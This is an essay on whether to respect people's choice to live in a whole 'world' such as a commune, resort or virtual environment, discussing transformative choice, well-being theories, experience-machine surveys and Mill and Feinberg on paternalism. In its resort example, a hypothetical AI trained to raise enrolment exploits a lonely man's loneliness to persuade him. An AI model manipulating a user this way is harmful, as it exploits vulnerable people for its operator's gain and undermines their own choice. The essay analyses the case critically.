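# Respecting people's choice of a world to live in, and how manipulation changes the case

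## What it means to defer to someone's choice of a world

Deferring to a person's choice means letting it settle the matter even when one thinks the choice is poor. Liberal societies expect this in most of private life. Adults choose their own work, friends and faith, and other people may argue with them but not force them. This expectation is harder to meet when someone chooses a whole way of living. People enter closed religious communities, join communes, spend most of their waking hours in virtual environments, or emigrate to countries with very different institutions, and some of them settle contentedly into lives that outsiders think are empty. Philosophers disagree about whether outsiders should respect such a choice and what respect would require. They also disagree about what changes when the wish to live that way came from years of advertising, an upbringing without alternatives,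 or an AI system built to persuade.

### Choosing a world and choosing a product

A world, in the sense used here, is a whole setting for a life, such as a commune, a virtual environment or a national society. It largely determines which activities, companions and information a person encounters from day to day. Buying a kettle leaves a person's options and tastes as they were, but someone who joins a commune gives up some options, such as private savings or an outside career, and over the years may come to want what the people around her want.

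The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit drew a similar contrast between small, medium and big decisions. Her example of a small decision, in *Big Decision* (2007), is taking a can of soup from a supermarket shelf when the shopper has no reason to prefer one can to another. *Transformative choice and "Big Decisions"* (Oxford University Press, 2021) compares medium decisions to planning the week's groceries, where weighing pros and cons works well because the shopper has stable preferences and some idea of prices. Big decisions irreversibly change what Ullmann-Margalit called the "rationality base", the beliefs and desires from which a person reasons. A person weighing a big decision therefore has to reason from an outlook that the decision will replace.

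Emigration is the plainest case of choosing a society. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), cites research by the social psychologist Anat Bardi suggesting that emigrants' values shift towards those of the country they move to. It is then unclear whether an emigrant's present or later values should guide her decision, and the two can favour different choices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that by her present values staying scores 6 and emigrating scores 3, but that once abroad she would score her new life at 8. Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a collective of past, present and future selves, each with some say. If her present values get weight *w* and her later values get the rest, emigrating scores 3*w* + 8(1 − *w*), which is more than 6 whenever *w* is below 0.4. The arithmetic doesn't determine *w*, and Pettigrew grants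 that a person's duties to her other selves leave a good deal of latitude.

L. A. Paul, whose book *Transformative Experience* (2014) revived interest in such choices, objects that this treats one's future self as a third party. The sum also assumes that the 3 and the 8 lie on one scale. Paul's own worry, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, is that nobody can know what certain experiences are like before having them (her main example is first-time parenthood), so nobody can reliably assign them a value in advance. Critics reply that this kind of knowledge comes in degrees. Marcus Arvan's entry in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020) describes a "silver standard": a childless person can still learn what broken sleep is like and watch friends cope with a baby. Testimony also helps, within limits. If half of new mothers call childbirth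 miraculous but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do, the figure of one half is no guide for a woman who plans to decline one. Similarly, reports from happy residents of a commune are useful to a newcomer who has reason to think she resembles them.

The critics seem right that a person can know enough to choose a world sensibly, particularly if she can try it first. A trial helps less with the problem that living there would change her values, since a short visit may end before they have changed much.

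### Three things that "respecting a choice" can mean

The weakest form of deference is non-interference, which means not stopping the person. Assistance is stronger and means helping to bring about what the person chose. Respecting a choice can also mean giving it evidential weight, or treating it as a sign of what is good for the chooser.

A case in T. M. Scanlon's *Preference and urgency* (1975) shows the difference between not interfering with someone's choice, helping them carry it out, and treating it as evidence of what is good for them. A man would go without a decent diet in order to build a monument to his god. Most people would agree that his neighbours may not stop him. Scanlon allows that the man may have some claim to help with the monument, but argues that it is weaker than a claim to help in getting enough to eat, even if both would burden the helpers equally and the man ranks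 the monument higher. Matt Bruenig, who quotes the passage on his website, thinks the argument is badly wrong, so the distinction between non-interference and assistance is open to dispute. The man's choice is also poor evidence of what is good for him, because he is building the monument for his god. His neighbours can therefore owe him non-interference while owing him little help and drawing no conclusion about his welfare.

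In *Respect for what?*, Kalle Grill explains why evidence differs from the other two. Grill takes respect to be directed at a person's will, and care at the person's well-being. To respect a preference is to believe one has some reason to satisfy it, which sometimes requires helping and sometimes only not interfering. A choice's weight as evidence belongs with care, because it matters to someone trying to work out what would be good for the chooser.

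The duty not to interfere with someone's choice can hold even when the evidence suggests that the choice is bad for them. In *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, Daniel Groll (2012) describes Bob, who needs a feeding tube after a stroke. Bob refuses the operation, though he understands that it carries little risk and that he will not get enough nutrition to survive without it. His doctor may think the tube would be good for him and may try to change his mind, but she must comply. Suppose she weighs Bob's refusal against his medical interests and holds off because the refusal outweighs them. She has done what Bob wants because he wants it, but she has also kept the decision for herself, since she would have sent him to surgery if the medical case had been slightly stronger. Groll argues that treating a competent person's will as one consideration among others can be disrespectful even when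 it outweighs the rest.

What a person chooses may also differ from what the person wants. John Stuart Mill gives the example of a man who starts across a bridge without knowing that it is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may seize him without really infringing his liberty, because he does not want to fall into the river. (Interfering only to check whether a choice is voluntary is called soft paternalism, and overriding a voluntary choice is called hard paternalism.) Grill thinks even a mistaken choice merits some respect, since people are in part what they do, and concludes that both choices and preferences count. When someone enters a commune under a false impression of it, respecting their choice and respecting their preferences may require opposite actions.

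Help from others matters more in the choice of a world than in most private choices. One person can build a small monument alone, but a virtual environment or a new society needs engineers, money and usually a law that permits it. People who want to live in one are therefore asking others to help them as well as not to interfere.

### When a choice is evidence

Economists often treat what people choose as a measure of how well off they are. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) deny that getting what one prefers is the same as faring well, because people can prefer what is worse for them out of false belief or concern for others. They defend the more modest claim that preferences are reliable indicators of a person's good when the person is pursuing that good and judges it reasonably well. In *Preferences in Welfare Economics*, Hausman (2011) argues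 that this claim holds whichever theory of welfare is correct.

Gil Hersch's *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?* sets out three conditions behind the proposal, each of which can fail by itself. The chooser must have true beliefs about the available options, unlike someone who does not know that a drink contains arsenic. She must be competent to judge what serves her well-being, and severe distress can undermine that competence. She must also be choosing for the sake of her own well-being, which a mildly hungry person is not doing when he gives his sandwich to a famished stranger.

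This approach is circular, because nobody can tell who judges well-being competently without some idea of what well-being is. Hausman responds by relying on platitudes, such as that enjoyment makes a life better and illness makes it worse. Hersch replies that the same platitudes would equally justify other measures, such as surveys of life satisfaction, and give no guidance when the measures disagree. Alexander Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, also finds the defence incomplete. The difficulty is acute for a pleasant but idle world, because it is a platitude that enjoyment is good, but also that it is good to learn things and be useful to somebody. We need a view about what makes a life go well to judge whether a person has chosen such a world well.

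### Three theories of a good life

The philosopher Derek Parfit sorted such views into three families in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984), and this division has become standard (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Well-Being*).

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain in it. For them a world of little value is one whose inhabitants feel little pleasure or a great deal of pain. What people there do all day matters only through how it feels. One objection asks a soul awaiting birth to choose between eighty years of rich human life and the life of a barely sentient oyster, faintly pleasant and as long as the soul likes. If only the intensity and duration of pleasure count, some length of oyster life must be the better choice. Certain hedonists accept this, while Mill answered that some pleasures are of higher quality than others. (The experience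 machine, an imaginary device that supplies any experience a person likes, is the other famous objection.)

Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that their desires are fulfilled. Parfit thought the plausible versions count only desires about one's own life. Many people want not to be deceived, so on such a version, deceiving them harms them even if they never find out. On this view, a world of little value is one that leaves people's desires about their own lives unfulfilled, or only seems to fulfill them.

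But worlds also produce desires, which is a problem for the theory. Parfit imagines giving someone a lifetime's supply of a drug that brings no pleasure or pain, only a strong craving for it each morning. If well-being were the sum of fulfilled desires, the addict would be better off with every dose. Parfit concludes that only global preferences count, meaning preferences about one's life, or some part of it, as a whole. Even these can rest on ignorance. The encyclopedia's entry on well-being describes an orphan, trained as a monk from the earliest age, who is offered work outside as a cook or gardener but stays because he has no conception of either. Many desire theorists therefore ask what a person would want if fully informed. But John Rawls imagines a brilliant mathematician who knows all the alternatives and still wants above all to count blades of grass. Some philosophers accept that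 counting grass is the best life for such a person, while others think the case refutes the theory.

Objective list theorists hold that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge, rational activity, developing one's abilities and being a good parent. His examples of bad things include deception, manipulation and the loss of liberty. On this view, a world can be pleasant and exactly what its inhabitants want but still have little value. Critics call the view elitist. Some defenders respond with a hybrid view, in which the listed goods benefit people only if they also enjoy or want them.

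Even for a desire theorist, people's contentment with their world does not settle whether it was the better choice for them. Parfit imagines choosing between going to a party and staying at home with *King Lear*, and supposes that he would never regret either choice. If the absence of regret showed that he had chosen the better evening, each evening would be better than the other, which is impossible. He proposes comparing how strongly he would prefer each evening if he had chosen it. So someone could be glad of her life from beginning to end even though another life would have been better for her.

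A theory of well-being also doesn't determine by itself how we should treat the person choosing. Someone can hold a highly demanding view of the good life and still forbid all paternalistic interference. On some readings, Mill came close to this position.

### The resort

Imagine an island resort that takes permanent residents. It is safe and comfortable. Staff cook, clean and look after the sick, and there is always another film, game or party. Hardly anyone works, studies, makes things or follows events outside. The residents say they are content. They are free to leave, but they paid for their places with most of their savings, and after some years few have a trade or a home to go back to.

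A hedonist will find little to criticise in the resort as long as the pleasure lasts. A desire theorist would have to ask what each resident wants from life as a whole. The resort does badly on Parfit's sample list of good things, since its residents gain little knowledge and seldom develop their abilities.

Four of the residents spend their days in much the same way. They arrived differently:

1. The informed guest talked to residents and to people who had left, stayed for a three-month trial, went home to think it over, and signed.
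2. The advertised guest had seen the resort's advertisements since her teens. They contained no outright lies, but by the age of forty she could hardly picture a good life anywhere else.
3. The persuaded guest put a question to the resort's website and ended up talking for weeks with an AI system that the company had trained to raise enrolment. It learned that he was lonely and kept coming back to the subject.
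4. The native was born there to resident parents. At eighteen she could have left, and she stayed.

The four choices differ in their value as evidence. The informed guest comes closest to meeting Hersch's conditions. The advertised guest may have her facts right, but she judges them by a standard the seller helped form. The native, like the monk, knows little about what she turned down.

A choice is evidence that an option suits the chooser to the extent that people it does not suit would choose differently. Suppose that after an honest trial, 60 per cent of the people whom the resort suits enrol, against 15 per cent of those whom it does not. An observer who began with even odds should then be 80 per cent confident that the resort suits someone who enrols. If instead the AI system enrols 90 per cent of the first group and 85 per cent of the second, the observer should be only about 51 per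 cent confident. These figures are invented, but the pattern holds for any recruiter, human or machine, that succeeds about equally well with both groups. The persuaded guest's family can therefore learn almost nothing from his signing about whether the resort is good for him. Whether they may stop him is a separate question, which depends on whether the choice was still his own.

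## Whether a freely chosen world can have little value

The persuaded guest's choice is suspect because of how he came to make it. The informed guest knew what the resort was like, tried it and had time to think. If her life there is still a poor one, a person can freely choose a world that has little value for them. Hedonists deny that her life is poor as long as she enjoys herself more than she would elsewhere. The best-known argument against hedonism is the experience machine thought experiment.

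### Nozick's experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick described a machine that gives its user any experience she likes. She floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, and it seems to her that she is writing a great novel or making a friend. She picks her experiences in advance, two years' worth at a time, and while she is inside she doesn't know she is in the tank. Other people can plug in too, so she doesn't have to stay out to look after them. Nozick expected most readers to refuse to plug in.

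In the passage known as *The Experience Machine*, Nozick gives three reasons for refusing to use the machine. People want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and Nozick thinks there is no answer to whether someone who has been in the tank for a long time is courageous, kind or witty. Finally, the machine confines its users to a reality that other people have made. Nozick also imagines a "transformation machine" that would turn users into whatever sort of person they wanted to be, and thinks people would refuse to rely on that too.

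A majority's refusal doesn't by itself show that contact with reality is good for people, any more than a widespread love of money shows that money is. Lorenzo Buscicchi, who wrote the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, therefore reads the argument as an inference to the best explanation. It runs roughly as follows:

1. If only experience matters to how well a life goes, then life in the machine is better for a person than an ordinary life with less enjoyable experiences.
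2. Most reasonable people would refuse the machine, even when told to ignore malfunctions and duties to others.
3. The best explanation of their refusal is that contact with reality matters to them for its own sake.
4. The best explanation of its mattering to so many people is that contact with reality is good for them.
5. So experience is not all that matters to how well a life goes.

Hawkins (2016) observes in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement* that many philosophers assume this refutes every theory on which only mental states count. Since about 2010, critics have gathered evidence against steps 2 and 3. A hedonist can also resist step 4. Bramble's *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* starts from the principle that something can benefit or harm a being only if it affects how that being's experiences feel. If this principle is right, people who care about reality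 for its own sake care about something that does them no good.

### What people choose when asked

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed Nozick's question by asking whether people already in an experience machine would leave it. He asked groups of 24 undergraduates to imagine learning that their brains had been plugged into one by mistake. They could stay, with no memory of being told, or go back to their real lives. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 87 per cent said they would stay if their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and half would stay if they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. When they were told nothing about their real lives, 46 per cent said they would stay.

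De Brigard concluded that people are averse to leaving the life they already live, whether it is real or virtual. Psychologists call an unjustified preference for the way things already are status quo bias. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, cites a demonstration in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random for filling in a survey. Around half would be expected to have got the one they liked less, but only about a tenth accepted an offer to swap.

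In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) tested several versions of the machine on first-year philosophy and marketing students. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original, 66 chose reality and the other 16 per cent chose the machine. When a reworded story asked whether a stranger called Boris should accept a permanent place in a machine, 43 of 82 students (52 per cent) favoured it, about 18 points more than favoured it for themselves. In another version, Boris had already spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, where he had nearly all his best experiences. Of the 77 students who read this version, 55 per cent chose the machine for him.

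The method of delivery also affects people's choices. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, compared the machine with a daily pill that makes a person's experiences almost only pleasurable and does not harm health in the long term. About 29 per cent of participants would enter the machine, and 53 per cent would take the pill. Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, thinks the pill poses a different question. Someone who takes it still has real friends and a real job, but she no longer feels sad when sad things happen.

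Support for the machine was higher in a later American survey. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, found that 42 per cent of 140 online participants thought they should, for their own sake, accept a permanent place in the machine. In a second scenario, where all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, 68 per cent of another 101 people accepted. In the first group, people interested in virtual reality and people who had recently felt depressed were more likely to favour the machine, although Weijers warned that he had tested many variables without correcting for how many he tested.

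### How much status quo bias explains

The philosopher Basil Smith objected in 2011 that De Brigard's groups were small and included only students. His own survey used a more varied group in two countries. According to Weijers, its result was fairly similar to that of De Brigard's closest version, 71 per cent against 59 per cent, so the use of students may not matter much.

Smith also explained the results differently, by pointing out that someone who unplugs loses everyone she knows. As Weijers (2019) summarises the point in *There's No Place Like Home*, wanting to keep the people and places one values is rational and needn't be a bias. The rise from 42 to 68 per cent when family and friends have gone suggests that relationships account for much of the result. But the friends of someone inside a machine are simulated. If it is rational to stay for their sake, then the experience of friendship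 is worth a great deal even when no friend exists, which supports hedonism.

Smith also argued that nobody filling in a questionnaire can get into the state of mind of someone who really faces such a choice. Buscicchi replies in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a detached judgment may be a better guide to what is good for someone, because fear affects it less. Smith's objection would also count against Nozick, who relied on his readers' imagination as the surveys do.

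Status quo bias can explain why Nozick's readers prefer to stay out of the machine while so many of De Brigard's students prefer to stay in. It doesn't explain why 13 of the 24 students who knew nothing about their real lives (54 per cent) chose to leave the only life they remembered. Neither pleasure nor familiarity was a reason to go. The sample is small and some may have been curious, but the obvious explanation is that some wanted a real life for its own sake.

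Causes other than status quo bias could also explain Weijers's results. The most direct way to remove the status quo from the story is to give Boris a past divided equally between machine and reality, but this raised support for the machine only from 52 to 55 per cent, which could easily be chance. An earlier version of the experiment, with 217 students, showed a larger rise, from 48 to 60 per cent. Most of the rise from 16 per cent came from rewording the story and asking about a stranger. Weijers thinks that asking about a stranger also weakens the bias, but people might equally be more willing to settle for pleasure on someone else's behalf.

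### Two lives that feel the same

Someone who votes for the machine does not have to be a hedonist. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that Boris's life in the machine is far more enjoyable than his real one. A person could think that reality is good in itself and still judge that so much extra pleasure outweighs it. De Brigard's results fit this view, since many more students chose to stay in the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was Monaco.

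Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy in either life, and gave it to 81 people recruited online. Seventy-three chose the real life for him. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had ticked the wrong box or believed the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

Critics think this choice is too easy, because the chooser gives up nothing by picking reality. Geist (2024), in *Is the Experience Machine Fatal to a Utilitarian Conception of Justice?*, sets out this "freebie problem" as a short calculation. Let *x* be the value of the experiences, which is the same in both lives. Let *y* be the additional value of living in the real world, if it has any, and let *p* be the chooser's confidence that only experience matters. The machine life is worth *x*, and the real life has an expected value of *x* + (1 − *p*)*y*. The real life therefore has the higher expected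 value unless *p* is exactly 1, so even someone who is 99 per cent sure of hedonism should choose it.

Rowland's questionnaire also had no option for "equally good", which Buscicchi considers a serious mistake. However, Rowland asked people to explain their answers. Only one of the 73 wrote that the choice made no difference, and most gave reasons implying that reality matters in itself. The survey is fair evidence that people think reality has some value. It can't show how much they value it, because nobody had to give anything up for it.

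Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, conclude that steps 2 and 3 of Nozick's argument are both false. They are right that there is no large and stable majority against the machine. But the hedonist needs people's concern for reality to fade once the distractions are removed, and it doesn't. In the version designed to remove as many distractions as possible, 45 per cent of students still thought that Boris should choose reality, even though he would lose a great deal of pleasure. The surveys show that reasonable people disagree about how much pleasure is worth giving up for reality, but they neither refute nor confirm hedonism.

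### The informed guest

Unlike people in the machine, the resort's residents know where they are, and their friends are real. If Nozick is right about why people refuse the machine, the resort's problem is that its residents do very little and have few chances to become courageous or kind. Surveys about simulated lives are only indirect evidence about the resort.

For a hedonist, the informed guest's life at the resort is poor only if she becomes bored or would have been much happier elsewhere. Her three-month trial is some evidence against both, though boredom may take longer to set in.

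Desire theorists have more trouble calling her life poor. She wants her life as a whole to be easy and entertaining, she knows the alternatives, and she gets what she wants. Buscicchi applies the same reasoning to the experience machine. Most people would do badly inside because they want to live in contact with reality, but the minority who want to plug in would be better off there. Such people aren't rare, since between 16 and 42 per cent of participants favoured swapping an ordinary life for the machine, and 68 per cent did when the scenario had their family and friends already in machines of their own. Bramble, in *Experience Machine* (2016), thinks Nozick meant the example to count against desire theories as well as hedonism.

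Desire theories are a form of subjectivism, the view that some things are good for us because of our attitudes towards them (Pallies 2025, *A Hedonic Subjectivism*). If that is the only way for things to be good for us, the guest's ignorance of history is no loss to her unless she cares about knowing some. A desire theorist could look for something else that she wants and isn't getting, such as being of use to her sister. The theorist could also ask what she would want under still better conditions, but she has already had good information and time to reflect. If neither turns anything up, the theorist should accept that the resort is a good place for her. Many people will find this acceptable, since she is the one who has to live her life and she understands it better than they do.

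Objective list theorists can point to what is missing, such as knowledge and the development of her abilities. They then have to explain who decides what goes on the list, since professors might rank knowledge higher than athletes would.

The usual reply is that nobody's authority makes an item good. A list theorist claims that knowledge benefits people and offers reasons, which others may dispute. A hedonist makes the same kind of claim about pleasure, the only item on the hedonist's list. This answers the complaint about arrogance, but it doesn't explain how to find out what belongs on the list. List theorists rely largely on considered judgments about particular cases, and the machine experiments show how far such judgments can shift with the wording. Training in philosophy seems to help only a little, since Guido Löhr's 2018 study, which Buscicchi describes, found philosophers only slightly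 more consistent than other people across different versions of the machine. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the others gave reasons that ignored or embellished the terms of the story.

List theorists also have to weigh enjoyment against other goods, because almost every list includes it. Someone who would otherwise live alone and in constant pain may do better at the resort than anywhere else open to her, however little she learns there. Buscicchi accepts that the same may be true of the machine for people with chronic pain or depression. A healthy person with a trade and close friends elsewhere would give up more for the resort's comforts. The same world can therefore be a poor choice for one informed guest and a sensible choice for another.

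So something like an objective list theory (or the hybrid view) must be correct if a person can choose a world freely and with full information, enjoy life there as much as any other life open to her, and still have a poor life. Such a theory is disputed, but it is hardly eccentric, since many people would have Boris give up pleasure for something he would never notice.

### Value for the inhabitants and value of the world

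A world can be good for everyone in it and still be worse than another world people could have made instead. Its value may depend on how many people live there, what it does to outsiders and how it treats animals, as well as on how well its residents' lives go for them. Suppose the resort houses a thousand residents on land and money that could have supported ten thousand people equally well. No resident is worse off for that, but someone who thinks additional happy lives make a world better will rank the resort low.

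Experiments on the machine don't always separate the two. In a 2021 study at a Chinese university, which Buscicchi also describes, Inglis asked participants to imagine every sentient being connected to a machine that produces constant, heroin-like pleasure. Only 5.3 per cent thought this a good future that we should want to achieve. Someone could reject this future while granting that each being in it feels as good as possible, because the question concerns the future as a whole. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, suggests that people's reactions to experience machines may not be about what is good for the person inside. The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer give one possible reason. If two lives feel identical, people may prefer the real one on moral grounds because someone living it can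 do some good for others.

The philosopher William MacAskill's *Better Futures* essays (2025), some of them written with Fin Moorhouse, are about the value of the world as such. One of them, *No Easy Eutopia*, describes a "common-sense utopia" whose inhabitants are happy, rich, at peace and free to live much as they please, in whichever culture suits them. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a single serious moral mistake could cost even this society most of the value it could have achieved. Its people might mistreat digital minds that turn out to be conscious, act on a false theory of well-being, or waste the resources available beyond Earth. They could make such a mistake freely and never regret it.

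The argument depends heavily on how the parts of a good future combine. Suppose five features matter equally, and a society achieves the full value of four of them but only a tenth of the fifth. The society reaches 82 per cent of the best result if the value of the whole is the average of the five, but only 10 per cent if the five multiply. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that something like multiplication is often right. Multiplication is plausible for some pairs of features, since on one common view the total value of a population is the number of lives times their average quality. It is less plausible for others, because a society with superb music and mediocre science doesn't seem to lose most of the value of its music.

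One can also reply that value levels off. If a flourishing world of ten billion people is already nearly as good as a world can be, the common-sense utopia falls only slightly short of the best possible world. Moorhouse and MacAskill answer that many views of this kind still set a standard that is hard to meet. For example, if the goods level off while the harms keep adding up, a small proportion of suffering in a very large civilisation could outweigh everything good in it. This answer doesn't work against someone who thinks that harms level off too, or who weighs good and bad together before applying the limit.

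Other critics will ask who has lost anything. On person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and people who never exist don't miss out on their lives. Using resources to support fewer people is then much less of a loss, though the mistreated digital minds would still have a complaint. A subjectivist about value might ask by whose standard the future falls short. In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse answer in part that people with different ideals could still trade. Those who care mainly about life on Earth might leave distant resources to people with larger ambitions, and both could get most of what they want.

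MacAskill's conclusion therefore rests on contested views about how value adds up. Even if it is true, it is no reason to keep the informed guest out of the resort for her own good, because the happy lives that the resort's money might have supported elsewhere would not have been hers. A friend who wants to stop her for her own sake has to show that the life is poor for her, and that this is enough to justify overriding her informed choice.

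## Autonomy and paternalism when the choice is informed

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill held that society may punish or restrain an adult only to prevent harm to other people, never just for her own good. This rule, known as the harm principle, applies to organised social pressure as well as to law, but it leaves other people free to advise her, argue with her or avoid her.

The informed guest, who chose the resort after a trial and time to think, is the clearest case for the principle because nobody has deceived or manipulated her. One argument for leaving her alone is that she has a right to run her own life, and another is that she probably knows what is good for her better than any official does. These arguments fail in different circumstances. In *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin finds both kinds of argument in Mill.

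### A right to run one's own life

Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, developed the argument from a right in *Harm to Self* (1986). Someone who endangers his life by rashness is still endangering his own life, which, Feinberg wrote, "belongs to him and to no one else". Applied to the informed guest, the argument runs:

1. A competent adult has a right to decide matters that mainly concern herself.
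2. The choice of a world to live in mainly concerns the person who will live there.
3. The guest's choice is voluntary enough to count as her own.
4. No gain to her own well-being can override her right.
5. So nobody may stop her for her own good.

In *On Liberty*, Mill discusses the objection that no choice mainly concerns the chooser, since everyone has relatives, creditors or neighbours. He grants that a man who squanders his money and then cannot support his family deserves blame and perhaps punishment. But the man's offence is neglecting his family, and he would be equally guilty if he had taken their money for a prudent investment. So if the guest has young children, others may insist that she provide for them before she goes. Force is not justified just because her sister will miss her or thinks she is wasting her talents. Mill also thought it tyrannical to punish idleness unless the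 idle person lives on public support or is breaking a contract, and the guest pays her own way.

The claim that no gain to her well-being can override her right is the most disputed part of the argument. Mill himself defended liberty by its long-run effects on human well-being, but Feinberg did not want liberty to depend on its effects. Arneson writes in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that Feinberg held that harm to someone who voluntarily accepts it is never a good reason for a criminal prohibition. Feinberg was less strict about other measures, and allowed that a government might tax cigarettes partly to discourage smoking.

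### Who knows what is good for her

The argument from knowledge makes no appeal to a right:

1. Adults usually know their own feelings and circumstances better than officials do, and care more about how their own lives go.
2. People who know more and care more usually choose better.
3. Officials cannot reliably pick out the people who are choosing badly.
4. Society should follow whichever practice makes people's lives go best.
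5. So society should leave such choices to the people who will live with them.

Mill claimed that the most ordinary man or woman has means of knowing their own feelings and circumstances "immeasurably surpassing" anyone else's. Officials have to work from general presumptions, which may be false, or may be true in general but not of the person concerned. He thought the strongest argument against interference was that the public usually interferes in the wrong place. A majority is at least judging its own interests when it decides how people should treat each other, but it often consults only its own tastes when it decides how someone else should live. His examples include the Puritans, who suppressed music, dancing and the theatre wherever they had the power.

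The claim about superior knowledge is weaker when someone is choosing a whole world than when she is making an everyday purchase. The guest knows what she enjoys and what she would be leaving behind. Someone who has followed a thousand residents for ten years knows more about what tends to happen to people there, but this is usually a reason to give her the records so that she has both kinds of knowledge. Mill gave government the role of collecting and distributing what people learn from their experiments in living. An official's better information justifies force only when there is no time to pass it on or the person can't understand it.

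People can also know what is good for them and fail to do it, as many smokers do. And officials can sometimes reliably recognise a bad choice because the danger is the same for everybody. Seasoning food with white poison from a salt shaker, for example, is a bad idea whatever a person's tastes. The resort is different because it may suit one healthy adult and bore another.

Even if most people choose well, a ban might do more good than harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 well-informed people apply to the resort. Living there would make 800 of them better off by one unit of well-being each and the other 200 worse off. A ban would deprive the 800 of 800 units in total, so it would do more good than harm if the other 200 would have lost more than four units each on average. Few will lose that much if residents can leave as soon as things go badly, but many might if they can never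 leave. This is why Dworkin thinks Mill's argument from consequences creates only a presumption against paternalism and can't support an absolute prohibition of it.

### The unsafe bridge and Feinberg's test

Mill's example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge shows how soft and hard paternalism differ. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the man speaks only Japanese, so a bystander who cannot warn him pulls him back and finds an interpreter. If the man says he didn't know the bridge was damaged, there is nothing more to decide. If he says he knew and wants to cross anyway, a soft paternalist must let him. A hard paternalist may still stop him if crossing would be bad enough for him.

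Mill held that a bystander may seize a man about to cross a bridge if it is certain to give way. If there is only a danger that it will, others should only warn him, because nobody else can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Mill made an exception for children and for people who are delirious or too excited or absorbed to think properly. Choosing a world nearly always involves a risk of misery rather than a certainty of it, so his advice would be to warn the informed guest and let her go.

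Feinberg turned the bystander's question into a general test. As Arneson explains it, a choice is less than fully voluntary if the person is coerced, relies on a mistake about relevant facts, is too emotional to think clearly, reasons badly or hardly thinks about it at all. Feinberg put these considerations on one scale and asked whether a choice is voluntary *enough*. The standard rises as the possible harm gets larger and harder to undo. A person can therefore book a weekend at the resort on a whim, but she needs to have thought much harder before committing the rest of her life to it. In a passage from "Legal Paternalism" quoted in *Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson, 1980), Feinberg also allows officials to stop someone temporarily to find out whether the choice is voluntary.

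The test is about how a person chooses, so a foolish choice can pass it. The guest's choice passes easily. Feinberg thought that counting blades of grass would be good for someone like Rawls's mathematician, whose deepest wish is to do it. He called cases of informed people with strange or perverse desires the "litmus test" for telling a liberal from a paternalist.

Officials may keep raising the standard for a voluntary choice until nobody who wants an unusual life can meet it. Arneson points out that if a choice counts as fully voluntary only when it follows correct values, soft paternalism becomes trivial. A waiting period for a permanent move is a fair check on whether someone means it. But ruling that nobody in her right mind could want to live at the resort is hard paternalism, even if officials present it as a judgment about voluntariness.

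Some liberals object that Feinberg's test already allows too much interference. Feinberg compared a person's autonomy to national sovereignty, and a country may base its economic policy on delusions without giving its neighbours a right to invade. Arneson uses the comparison to argue that a consistent defender of sovereignty would also protect rash choices. A man who races his car down a foggy road, for example, may be acting entirely in character and be proud of being that kind of man. The best answer is that holding him up for an hour does him very little harm if he means to take the risk, and may save his life if he doesn't. This justifies delaying him, but not stopping him permanently.

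Feinberg also gave the present self authority over the future one. Suppose young people know that most older smokers regret having started, and they start anyway because they like how it looks. Their later regret doesn't make the choice involuntary. By the same reasoning, an official can't justify keeping the guest out by predicting that in ten years she will be grateful. Such predictions may often be true, since a new world can change what a person values. An advantage of Feinberg's view is that it doesn't let whoever makes the prediction decide for her.

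### Contracts of slavery and worlds without an exit

In *On Liberty*, Mill agreed with English law that a contract to become a slave should be void, an apparent exception to the rule that adults may dispose of their own lives. He concluded that the principle of freedom cannot require that a person be "free not to be free". The usual reason for not interfering with a person's choice is regard for his liberty, but a man who sells himself into slavery gives up all later use of it. His choice would normally also be evidence that his situation is desirable to him, or at least bearable, but once he cannot leave, staying is no longer evidence of either.

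The argument clearly covers a resort that signs people up for life and has guards bring back anyone who runs away. Mill thought his reasons had "far wider application" than slavery. He suspected that people should have some liberty to withdraw from any engagement that isn't about money, and he cited Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that contracts for personal services should bind people only for a limited time. A person who withdraws may still owe something to those who relied on her. But a court can refuse to enforce a lifetime contract without stopping anyone from moving to the resort or staying there until they die.

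Some worlds could keep people from leaving without any contract. The resort might be a place from which no ship returns, or a virtual environment might require irreversible surgery. No court has to enforce anything in these cases, so the only way to protect a person's future freedom is to stop her from going. Mill's position here is unclear. He would only warn a man who chooses to risk death, which ends freedom more completely than any voyage. But if freedom doesn't include the freedom to give it up, the guest can't appeal to freedom against someone who stops her.

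Whether a permanent choice resembles slavery depends partly on how much freedom the person has afterward. A slave's owner decides nearly everything for him. Someone who emigrates for good to a country with free institutions can still choose her work, friends and opinions, and very few people would compare her to a slave. A one-way resort where the managers decide how residents spend their days is closer to slavery, even if the managers are kind.

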